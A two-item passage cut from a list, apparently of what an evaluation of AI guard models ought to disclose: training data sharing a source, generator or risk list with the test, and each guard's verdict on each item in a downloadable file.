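- any training data that share a source, a generator or a list of risks with the test;
- every guard's verdict on every item, in a file that others can download.
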